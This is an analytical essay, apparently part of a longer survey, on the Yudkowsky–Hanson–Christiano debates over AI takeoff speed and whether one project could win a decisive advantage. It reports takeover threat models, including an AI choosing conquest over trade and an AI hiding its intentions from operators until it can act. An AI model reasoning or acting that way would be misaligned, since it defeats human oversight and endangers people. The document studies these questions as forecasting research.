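In the same thread, Yudkowsky considered an AI with its own goals that could either share its technology and trade or take over the universe. He supposed that trading was worth 10 "utilons", units of whatever the AI values, and that taking over was worth 1,000. He assumed that the AI already had a decisive advantage and could be sure of success, so he concluded that it would take over.

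The figures are invented, but they show how lopsided he thinks the choice would be. Even if a failed takeover would leave the AI with nothing, his figures make trying the better bet whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If trade were worth 500, the chance would have to be above 50%. So the comparison depends on how much the AI could get peacefully and on whether its rivals could stop it. The argument is about what an AI would do with a decisive advantage, and it gives no reason to think that any AI will get one.

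### Local and distributed explosions

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tries to make the debate more precise. He asks how much an AI would improve by using its intelligence to improve itself, and borrows the reactor's *k* as a rough measure. With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", and millions of machine geniuses might achieve only a little more than one would. With *k* slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion", in which the whole economy speeds up but no AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. He thinks this is roughly Hanson's view. An "intelligence explosion" needs a *k* far above 1.

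He then considers why growth that builds on itself hasn't already produced a single winner among countries. If knowledge leads to more knowledge, the country that knows the most should keep pulling ahead. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans did pull away from those of chimpanzees, because their useful genes did not spread to the other species. The question for AI is whether advances will spread between projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as useful genes stay within a species.

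Yudkowsky describes two extremes. In the local extreme, a few secretive projects use incompatible designs, and one of them makes a basic improvement that the others lack. That project's AI gains most of its power near the end of the takeoff, so a rival only seven days behind is too late. If capability doubled every day, the leader would be 128 times as capable as that rival. In the distributed extreme, many similar AI systems can easily exchange improvements. Each developer earns more by selling a discovery than by hiding it, and followers can catch up with few resources. By the time anyone has solved 90% of an important problem, somebody else has already solved 88% of it.

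These features need not occur together, but Yudkowsky thinks one of them can outweigh the rest. He imagines a simple trick that gives its finder superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds. The next project is very unlikely to find the same trick during those five seconds, however many projects there are and however freely they normally share. He says even he doesn't find this example plausible, but he uses it to show that large enough returns lead to one winner almost regardless of everything else.

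Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme "mostly because" he expects returns that large. The variety of AI designs, a large part of his argument in 2008, is now a lesser reason. He accepted that Hanson might be right that successful methods would replace many of the competing designs. He had also seen chess programs improve faster after their developers began to publish the code. Together these moved him "significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable", meaning a world of many AI systems that improve together. He even allowed that the result might be close enough for policy to decide, which would put AI near the somewhat steep landscape of 2008.

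By 2013, Yudkowsky expected one winner mainly because he expected very fast growth. The five-second example can't show that growth will be that fast. If growth is slower, the number of projects and the ease of copying matter again.

Yudkowsky was also unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. His upper limit was an AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann, running at high speed in many copies and working on computer science. He guessed that something well below this would be enough, but that it would take much more than an improved compiler. Researchers had kept building systems that searched more possibilities or searched more intelligently, and none had yet started an explosion. He therefore gave the next such advance much less than a 50% chance of starting one, but gave a much higher chance that some such advance would do so over the coming decades.

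### What deep learning changed

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture and that good architecture came mostly from deep insights. This made it easier to imagine one group discovering something the others did not understand. The most successful AI systems since then have come from deep learning, in which programmers set up a large neural network and a training procedure, and the network learns most of its abilities from data.

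In written comments in September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning in the 2010s had scaled up and become general much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He still thought it very likely that an AI somewhat above the human level, and perhaps even one below it, could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. Separately, he thought that AI ability might rise a great deal before then simply because developers used more computing power and longer training. The two kinds of growth might happen at nearly the same time, but either could happen without the other.

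Yudkowsky took the success of deep learning as a warning that events could be more extreme than his argument required. That success supports his belief that AI can progress quickly, but it doesn't clearly support his belief that the progress will stay within one project. A project that advances by training larger networks with methods its rivals also know has less to keep secret than one that depends on a unique insight, though its rivals may not be able to afford the same computers.

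The rise of large language models also resembles a path that Yudkowsky had considered unlikely. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he allowed that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability before it could do much to improve itself, and said this would count against him to some degree. He ruled out the AI continuing smoothly past the smartest humans without ever understanding its own workings or starting an intelligence explosion. That outcome would be much harder to reconcile with his theory.

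### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast, local takeoff shaped his view of *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to have. If one system will soon be powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting or replacing it, its makers have to get its goals right before then. Companies can fix a mistake in an ordinary product in the next version, but after a mistake with this system, there might be nobody left to build another. In 2013 he wrote that "we probably only get one chance" to build something smarter than ourselves that cares about the future the way we do.

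The number of winners also affects what counts as success. Yudkowsky notes that in a distributed takeoff, it would help if even some of the AI systems were friendly to humans. One friendly system among a million cooperating systems might secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, which would still be an enormous amount. In a local takeoff, everything depends on the leading project. Caution could also slow that project, since its researchers might insist on proof that each self-modification was safe before allowing it. It would then need a lead large enough to absorb the delay.

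Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued again that humanity will get only a single chance in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers have disagreed about whether their argument still depends on a fast, local takeoff.

Some critics argue that without a fast takeoff inside one project, there will be no single AI that developers must get right. They expect many AI systems to take over more and more of the world's work over a long period. In their view, developers can release an imperfect system, see how it fails and correct the next one, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved alarmingly in 2023. One critic compares the process to genetic engineering. If each generation of engineered humans were a little more capable than the last, they might eventually hold most positions of power,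 but nobody could name the day someone built "the superhuman" that took over.

The book's defenders reply that its argument is about superintelligence, and that even slow progress must at some point produce the first AI that could take over if its goals were wrong. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, and many defenders would welcome a long period in which to do so. But in their view, a failed takeover by a weak AI does not give anyone experience of controlling an AI that would have succeeded, so even in a slow takeoff developers would face that task for the first time.

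The critics can accept this reasoning and still deny that such an attempt will ever come. If other AI systems and human institutions improve along with the strongest AI, they may always be able to contain it. Some defenders answer that people could lose control gradually, well before any obvious takeover, as companies and governments come to depend on AI too heavily to turn back. Correcting each version also helps little if competitors gain an advantage by skipping the corrections.

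The defenders are right that people could lose control without a fast, local takeoff. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008, that even if AI systems shared every improvement with each other, biological humans could not install those improvements and would fall behind. But this version of the argument no longer leads to a single winner, because many AI systems could displace humanity together and then divide the world among themselves.

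## Hanson's case for growth shared across an economy

Hanson also expected very fast growth. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he described history as a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls *growth modes*, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps he lists are animal brains (about 600 million years ago), humans (about 2 million years ago), farming (about 10,000 years ago) and industry (about 200 years ago).

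Hanson estimated from the earlier jumps that another was perhaps already due and would be well overdue within a century. He expected the change to be over within a few years, after which the economy would double every week to month. The world economy now doubles roughly every two decades. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore about how local the growth would be. He expected many firms and countries to speed up together, so he gave Yudkowsky's scenario less than a 1% chance.

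Four jumps are not much to base a forecast on, and Hanson gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. The record also mixes measures. In a later debate on the podcast Doom Debates, he said that world output covers only the last three periods, and that brain size was the best measure he could find for the period before humans. Yudkowsky thought such trends could break, as house prices did when they fell after rising for years.

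Past jumps also differed in how widely they spread their gains. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and dominated much of the world for a time, but other countries built factories too. Hanson attributed the difference to leakage, since chimpanzees could not copy human inventions but people could copy each other's farms and machines. He expected AI advances to leak as those in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same history because he expected AI systems to be almost as bad at exchanging improvements as separate species.

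### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that depends on a loop in which tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. He accepts that a short loop with strong links can produce a burst of progress. But he says such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world's growth rate. He asks what would convince an investor that UberTool had found another one.

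The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's attempt to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what computers would be good for years before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

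In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Engelbart is only one case, and his loss of funding may have mattered as much as the missing insights. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse hardly makes anyone better at inventing things, which is a real difference from AI. But his reply doesn't address Hanson's point about small insights. A project with a brilliant new design still has to make the design work, and people outside the project may have much of the knowledge it needs.

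Near the end of the debate, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson restates the disagreement in terms of *architecture*, the basic design of an AI system, and *content*, the many pieces of knowledge it contains. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers share standard architectures, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To get far ahead through architecture, a project would need a long run of deep insights, each making its system just capable enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2^20), which Hanson says would be "nowhere near enough".

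Whether a millionfold improvement would be enough depends on where the system starts. If a research team with a billion-dollar budget became a million times more productive, it would produce several times as much as the whole world economy. A program as weak as the general-purpose AI of 2008 might still achieve little after the same improvement. More importantly, Hanson questions whether such a run of insights exists. In his experience of AI research, he had seen endless variations on a few old architectures.

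He was also suspicious of equations in which intelligence grows towards infinity. Anyone can get that result by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In a real economy, dozens of factors usually change together, with several such loops among them, and overall growth still tends to be steady and exponential.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had singled out changes to the process of improvement, such as sex in evolution or writing and science in human culture. Hanson replied that farming probably led to writing, not the other way round. He thought industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking, which had appeared in many earlier societies without much effect. He concluded that an AI able to rewrite itself might lack the wisdom to do so usefully. Yudkowsky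 said he had never claimed that only changes to the process mattered, and that ordinary inventions could have huge effects too. That qualification makes his view more plausible but harder to test against history.

### Outside suppliers and standard designs

In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he quoted in the debate, Hanson says that people imagining the future tend to picture autarky, in which small groups can supply all their own needs, much like the tribes humans evolved in. His examples include self-sufficient space colonies and factories that can make anything without outside parts.

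Hanson thinks a local takeoff needs similar assumptions. Progress in AI would have to depend only on advances in AI, which a small group could keep producing by itself, and those advances alone would have to be enough for the group to take over the world.

Hanson added that even highly automated production need not be local. Different groups might each automate one stage of manufacturing and send the parts to one another. Yudkowsky offered computing as a possible counterexample. Specialised machines elsewhere could do many calculations faster than an ordinary computer, and sending them the data would cost almost nothing, yet most computers do their own work. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably each well suited to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew whether future conditions would make them more or less local.

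So far, the AI industry has looked more like Hanson's picture of specialised groups that supply one another. Most leading developers depend heavily on processors designed by Nvidia, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Suppliers take a share of the profits, and they or their governments can cut off a project's supplies. But suppliers don't necessarily help the second-best developer, because they may prefer to serve the leader.

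Hanson also answered Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems with different designs can't exchange what they learn. In *Shared AI Wins*, he says almost every new technology begins with a confusing variety of designs. People tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before settling on the designs that now seem obvious. He expected AI designs to converge in the same way, especially once companies were selling AI, since commercial developers try harder than academic ones to follow standards and share code.

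### What makes one competitor pull ahead

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added several of his own, marked (Y) below.

| Condition | What widens the gap | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Competitors start with unequal resources; winners gain an advantage in the next round; the first to arrive can seize something valuable and defend it cheaply | Competitors buy inputs from each other; authorities limit how much one firm can win |
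| Lumpiness of design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices; competitors have very different designs (Y); a system's output quickly improves the system itself (Y) | Quality depends on many small choices |
| Leakage and standards | Laws stop competitors from sharing information; one actor can keep others from using a resource or design (Y) | Rivals can see what the leader is doing; common standards help them use what they see; competitors share values or make binding deals to divide the gains (Y) |

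*Lumpiness* here means that a few large steps account for much of the progress. A simple model shows how it can widen the gaps between projects. Suppose each project makes *n* independent design choices, has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and has a quality equal to its number of correct choices. The typical spread between projects, as a fraction of average quality, is then 1/√*n*. It is 50% with four choices, 10% with a hundred, and 1% with ten thousand. But real projects don't choose at random. A laboratory with better researchers will get more of the small choices right too, so its lead may not shrink this much.

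With more competitors, the best is likely to be closer to the second best but further above the average. Longer and more expensive contests tend to widen the gaps between competitors.

Yudkowsky focused mainly on differences in design, advantages that build on earlier wins, and how quickly a system can use its output to improve itself. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson didn't see why earlier wins should help an AI more than a team of human toolmakers.

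People can change some of these conditions. Hanson suggests that AI developers who fear a rival's success could exchange company shares or agree to share certain kinds of information. He would also require developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems might plausibly cause. Developers and insurers worried about the cost would then test for dangers and slow down where necessary.

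### Emulations, and the leader's profits

In 2008 Hanson thought that emulations would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, perhaps within two to six decades. They could do the same work as the people whose brains they copied. Once an emulation cost less to run than a human worker's wages, the supply of skilled workers would depend mainly on the supply of computers. Faster emulations could then work on better computer chips, which would make it cheaper to run more emulations. Hanson thought the whole economy might reach a much higher growth rate this way.

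*Emulations Go Foom* describes how the race to build the first emulation might go. When an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail, and the others learn from their mistakes. One group eventually produces a sane and cooperative emulation, but at first it is expensive to run. Hanson finds it hard to see how that group could be much more than a year ahead.

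The leading group then has to cut costs by finding many small savings, and it may not be the first to sell emulations or to make them really cheap. Selling them risks leaking its methods, but the revenue is hard to resist. Regulators also have to approve the product, and customers have to reorganise their businesses around it. The leader might make trillions of dollars, and its country might become as dominant as Britain once was, but Hanson didn't think either could take over the world.

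At the growth rate Hanson himself predicted, a one-year lead would mean a much larger gap in capability. If the leader's capability doubled every month and its rivals learned nothing from it, a year's head start would leave it about 4,000 times ahead. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on rivals catching up while emulations are still expensive, or buying them from the leader before growth becomes that fast.

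Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that the leader would wait for its rivals. A project with cheap emulations could use them to improve its own technology instead of selling them. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he describes this with a model that amounts to:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations, *h* is the project's stock of computer hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. With fixed hardware, *s* grows at a steady exponential rate only if *e* rises in proportion to *s*. The growth rate falls if *e* rises more slowly than that, and increases if *e* rises faster. Ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast. Shulman points out that a government could supply the hardware almost at once by giving the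 project a large share of the country's data centres. A project that had employed thousands of people might then have millions of emulated researchers.

Shulman also thought that copies of one carefully chosen person could form an exceptionally united group. The project could test copies for loyalty and go back to earlier versions if their values changed. Hanson replied that most projects would want profits, so they would choose people for their sanity and earning power. He added that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that learning to change human nature would take time. Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Hanson's forecast depends on governments mostly letting companies sell emulations like other products.

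Hanson did accept that one group might gain enormous wealth if the technologies for emulation arrived in the wrong order. Emulation requires detailed brain scans, accurate models of brain cells and affordable computers. If affordable computers come last, emulations will be expensive at first and will replace human workers gradually as computing gets cheaper. But if one group makes the final breakthrough in cell models when computing already costs far less than human wages, it can immediately run huge numbers of emulated workers and use the profits as it likes. Bostrom later called this kind of situation an overhang.

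### How expecting one winner could produce one

Such a group would be most dangerous if it already believed it was fighting a war. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson defines a total war as one in which people believe that the other side is committed to complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. If one substantial group thinks this way about a new technology, the others may have to do the same.

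A major new technology also makes the result of an existing conflict less certain, which gives hope to the weaker side and frightens the stronger one. Hanson thinks people are too ready to see technology as a war. He says governments have wasted money on many projects to win supposed technological races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first. For the same reason, he warned that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if the AI could never do so.

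Yudkowsky answered that AI would advance in sudden jumps, so the technology itself would give someone the option of taking over, whatever people believed beforehand.

Given Hanson's warning, races between governments or companies are poor evidence that Yudkowsky was right about the technology, since competitors may be racing only because they expect a single winner. The warning doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong, though.

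### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In 2023 a reader went through the published debate, which includes later material from 2011 and 2013, and scored the predictions that events had begun to test. Hanson came out slightly ahead. Others disputed several of the scores, and some of the evidence has since changed.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, lead to capable AI? | It was promising | Almost certainly not | Favours Yudkowsky |
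| Would emulations come before other kinds of AI? | Probably | Probably not | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Would AI developers share designs and improvements? | Yes, as designs converged | Only with great difficulty | Mostly favours Hanson |
| Would capable AI need enormous computing power? | Computing power would matter a great deal | Algorithms would matter more | Mostly favours Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge that humans have accumulated? | Yes, a great deal of it | Good design could replace much of it | Mixed |
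| Would progress come from a few large insights? | No, mostly from many small ones | Yes | Disputed |

The sharing of improvements among AI developers matters most for the number of winners. Almost all leading AI systems now use neural networks, and most use versions of one architecture, the *transformer*, which Google researchers published in 2017. Much as Hanson predicted, an improvement to transformers can help with language, images and speech, and engineers can take it with them to another company.

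It is less clear whether finished AI systems can exchange what they have learned. Developers can connect a language model to a model that handles images, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their internal numbers. Critics of the 2023 scores pointed out that averaging usually works only for models that share their early training, and that developers train most new models largely from scratch. But developers can teach a weaker model some of a stronger one's skills by training it on the stronger model's answers, even if they can't see inside the stronger model. Companies may also choose not to share, and the leading ones now keep many of their training methods secret.

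Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The rapid progress that began in 2012 depended instead on graphics processors and ever larger training runs. From 2012 to 2020, the amount of computing used in the largest runs doubled about every six months. Critics replied that algorithms also improved quickly, and that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. But a project that needs a giant data centre for training is harder to hide, and depends on more outside companies, than the basement project Yudkowsky sometimes imagined.

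The evidence on how much AI needs to learn from human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view, while Hanson called it weak evidence because the program did only one thing. Language models then became far more general by learning from much of what people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. More recently, developers have added long periods of training in which models solve problems by trial and error, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

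People still disagree about whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in hundreds of small ways. Others mainly credited one simple architecture and much more computing power. The success of that approach was awkward for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had admired Cyc and expected intelligence to need many specialised parts, so a single network that learned many different skills from text should have surprised him. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks to build AI.

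These results show that several conditions Hanson expected to keep competitors close together have appeared. They don't settle the main dispute, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once an AI could improve itself rapidly.

### Lumpy progress and Hanson's later views

In later years Hanson put more weight on lumpiness. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he explains how it affects when human-level AI arrives and how much warning people get. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI depends on one huge advance that could come at any time, it has about a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year, and people have good reason to prepare now. If it depends on many small advances, it will probably arrive fairly close to the average date, and people will see it coming.

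Hanson thinks the evidence favours small advances. The most cited research papers account for only a small share of all citations, and he says the pattern is similar in every academic field. The best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with no single jump making up much of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, was a large advance, but said it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He told AI Impacts that examples of large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind, especially evidence that human brains differ importantly in design from those of other primates.

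Citations are an indirect measure because they show how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Other developers can also use a large advance they didn't invent. The transformer was one of the biggest advances in recent AI research, but Google published it, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. For one project to pull far ahead, progress would have to be lumpy, and the project would have to keep its large advances private.

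Hanson returned to foom in several posts collected in *Our Future*. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagined someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself, then improves the theory, and soon makes everything around him better. Hanson thinks "intelligence" may be a similarly broad word for many separate mental abilities, with no single theory that improves them all. In *Foom Update* (2022), he still considered foom possible but unlikely, and said that recent AI systems were impressive but did essentially nothing to improve themselves. That observation is now out of date, since AI systems write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them, though people still direct the work.

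Hanson's forecasts of when AI will arrive look weaker than his argument about locality. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the AI boom at the time looked much like earlier ones. Language models have since become useful for such a wide range of work that the comparison is hard to defend. But even if he is badly wrong about the date, he could still be right that many firms will share the gains.

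In the Doom Debates episode, Hanson said he judged progress mainly by the share of jobs that machines could do more cheaply than people, and he found it quite plausible that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. He also restated his case against local growth, arguing that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the whole for long and that they do best by trading with everyone else. He said growth has usually depended more on the spread of inventions than on the inventions themselves.

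The host, Liron Shapira, replied that one part of a superintelligent AI could pass a discovery to another in less than a millisecond. This would remove the delay in spreading inventions that Hanson considers most important, but only within that AI. Rival projects could spread discoveries among their own systems just as quickly, so the leader would still need another advantage to stay ahead, such as better methods or more computers.

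## Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Hanson's picture relied partly on emulations, which machine learning has since overtaken. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues for a gradual takeoff without relying on them. He agrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal, and thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely because people will use powerful AI to build better AI. Their main disagreement is over the period before anyone has a superintelligent AI, when Christiano expects weaker systems to transform the economy and give several actors great military power. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over the essay almost line by line.

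### The world-output test

Christiano wanted a prediction that events could prove wrong. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, he expects it to double in eight years before it doubles in two. If output doubles in *n* years, its average annual growth is 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which gives these rates:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
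|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3% (roughly the present rate) |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as gradual, because a four-year period that ends with a one-year doubling also contains a doubling.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be quick. Christiano expects growth to keep accelerating along a roughly hyperbolic curve. In the simplest version, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months. All the doublings after the first take four years in total, so the world would go from 19% annual growth to the point where the formula breaks down in eight years. Christiano expects a gap of years, not months, between AI that produces 50% annual growth and AI that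 produces 100%.

### Why a slightly worse system should come first

Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would bring.

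The first premise is plausible because a crude version of something is usually easier to build than a good one. Christiano supports the second with the history of technology. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he says that AI will develop like computers, airplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else. He treats nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible case.

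Christiano also gives a financial reason. Suppose a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because that AI would have earned enormous profits for six months.

Yudkowsky thinks the second premise is badly wrong because an earlier system can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the effect. For example, nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The environment can also turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in behaviour. An AI has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean from its operators, and a reason to strike once it can hide everything.

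Christiano answered that he had no strong view about systems containing 90% of the technology. His claim is about performance, namely that whatever the most dangerous system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. This answers the Bitcoin example, but it makes the second premise harder to establish, because a long list of similar components no longer supports it. Christiano needs evidence that the abilities that matter, including research and military planning, will improve smoothly too.

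**Chimpanzees and humans.** The evolution of human intelligence seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so there was little selection pressure for a simple change that could make them much better at both. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should find such changes early.

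*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it creates one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had overlooked something obvious for years.

Yudkowsky still thinks the jump shows that a modest change in design can bring a wide range of new abilities. AI developers might find such a change before their less general systems have had much effect on the economy.

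In their discussion with Cotra, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to work out what had changed in the brain. Christiano thought most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans came from brain size, or from other changes already under way in primates. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, had not become as intelligent. He thought humans' ancestors must have had better algorithms. Cotra pointed out that this was evidence of a change somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not necessarily after the split with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his view didn't require a major change after the split in the same way, though he still expected many smaller ones.

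That concession makes the comparison weaker evidence for a single missing piece that arrives at the last moment, but there is still a large difference in what humans and chimpanzees can do. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author shifts only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Christiano sees little reason to expect one "secret sauce" that turns weak AI into AGI. He says large jumps do happen, but mostly where few people have been working. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, which was close to the trend. He conceded that a later version was probably about ten years ahead of the trend,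 but said that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind.

Christiano says there will be an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is one that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops don't work that way, and returns to his example of nuclear piles just below and just above the critical point.

To compare their views, Christiano asked how long each AI system would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a system able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about how much earlier. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess the slower system would come about 13 years earlier and would reach superintelligence long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky expected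 a threshold below which a system would never reach superintelligence on its own and above which it would do so quickly.

Christiano's gradual takeoff still ends with very rapid progress. If AI and humans work separately on improving AI, he expects AI to take over the work when its progress becomes as fast as the humans'. Each doubling of AI output might take a year until then. The next might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so that all the later doublings together would take about a year.

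Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would go from bad to slightly less bad, and would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. So far this has held up well, since AI systems now write much of the code at some AI companies. That doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. But as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, Yudkowsky has to assume a strange sequence in which AI helps a little with research, then further progress adds almost nothing, and then superintelligence arrives.

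Christiano does think a hard takeoff is very likely in one scenario, where people refuse or are unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly start using it.

### From a gradual takeoff to many actors

If the second-best AI is almost as useful as the best, the leader can't easily overpower its rivals. By the same reasoning, Christiano argues that if an AGI would give one project a decisive strategic advantage, someone else could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large military advantage, then used it to take that project's resources. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that in a gradual takeoff, ordinary political and economic competition would determine the future, although the American and Chinese governments and the largest companies would have more influence than most.

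The weak point in Christiano's argument is that the slightly worse AI might belong to the leader. His two premises concern when systems of a certain ability first exist, but the number of winners depends on who owns them. The premises support an expectation of many winners only if rivals respond to the profits from each version by building something similar.

Christiano allows that a 12-month lead might be decisive, but he compares getting one to having airplanes 30 years early, which would be a huge advantage but very hard to obtain. Growth rates help explain the comparison. When output doubles every year, a 12-month lead amounts to one doubling, which takes about 23 years at today's 3% growth. So if it is as hard as before to get a given amount of progress ahead, a project would rarely lead by a whole year during a takeoff.

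As with Bostrom's argument, the conclusion changes if leads stay fixed in calendar time instead. Even in a gradual takeoff, a leader 12 months ahead would be 16 times as capable as its rival once capability was doubling every three months.

Christiano's test also allows the gradual growth to take place inside a large firm rather than being widely shared, as long as it is big enough to show up in world output. In 2021 he noted that Google was already about 1% of the US economy and imagined that it and similar companies might reach 10% to 20%. He said this kind of wide adoption need not involve many people. If a few companies own that much of the economy, the gaps between them determine whether there is one winner or several. Kokotajlo has argued that one project could still gain a decisive lead in such a world.

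### The 2021 debate about investment

Christiano's argument therefore depends heavily on competition, which became the main subject of his debate with Yudkowsky. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this to reach trillions before AI could take over its own development. A small team can pull far ahead in a neglected field like computer Go, but it would have much more trouble doing so in an industry that had already spent trillions, because someone would have pursued any easy improvement early.

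Yudkowsky didn't trust investors to be that thorough. Important inventions often come from an unusual prototype at the edge of a large field. People were spending plenty of money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but it didn't produce a slightly worse aeroplane the year before. In his view, Christiano's argument requires a world with no valuable secrets, where everyone can see which research will succeed and pays for it as soon as it becomes worthwhile. Such a world would have built vaccine factories before Covid-19 arrived.

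He accepted that AGI might come from an existing gold rush, with dozens of competitors making small improvements, but thought one of them might still get ahead, as the chip manufacturer TSMC had done despite its competitors' enormous investments.

Christiano replied that TSMC's lead was small compared with what Yudkowsky was imagining, and that companies stood to gain far less from overtaking it than was at stake in AI. He estimated that Nvidia's lead in AI processors let it charge about ten times their cost at the time, and he expected competition to erode that lead. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies involved in AI. This was a poor prediction, because demand for AI processors grew enormously and most leading developers still depend heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia's success shows that large profits don't always lead rivals to catch up within a few years,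 though it doesn't show that an AI laboratory could keep a similar lead.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would have much effect on world output, however much people invested in it. Governments take years to approve medicines and self-driving cars, and many cities restrict new housing. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval still takes months. He expected output to stay close to its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass governments.

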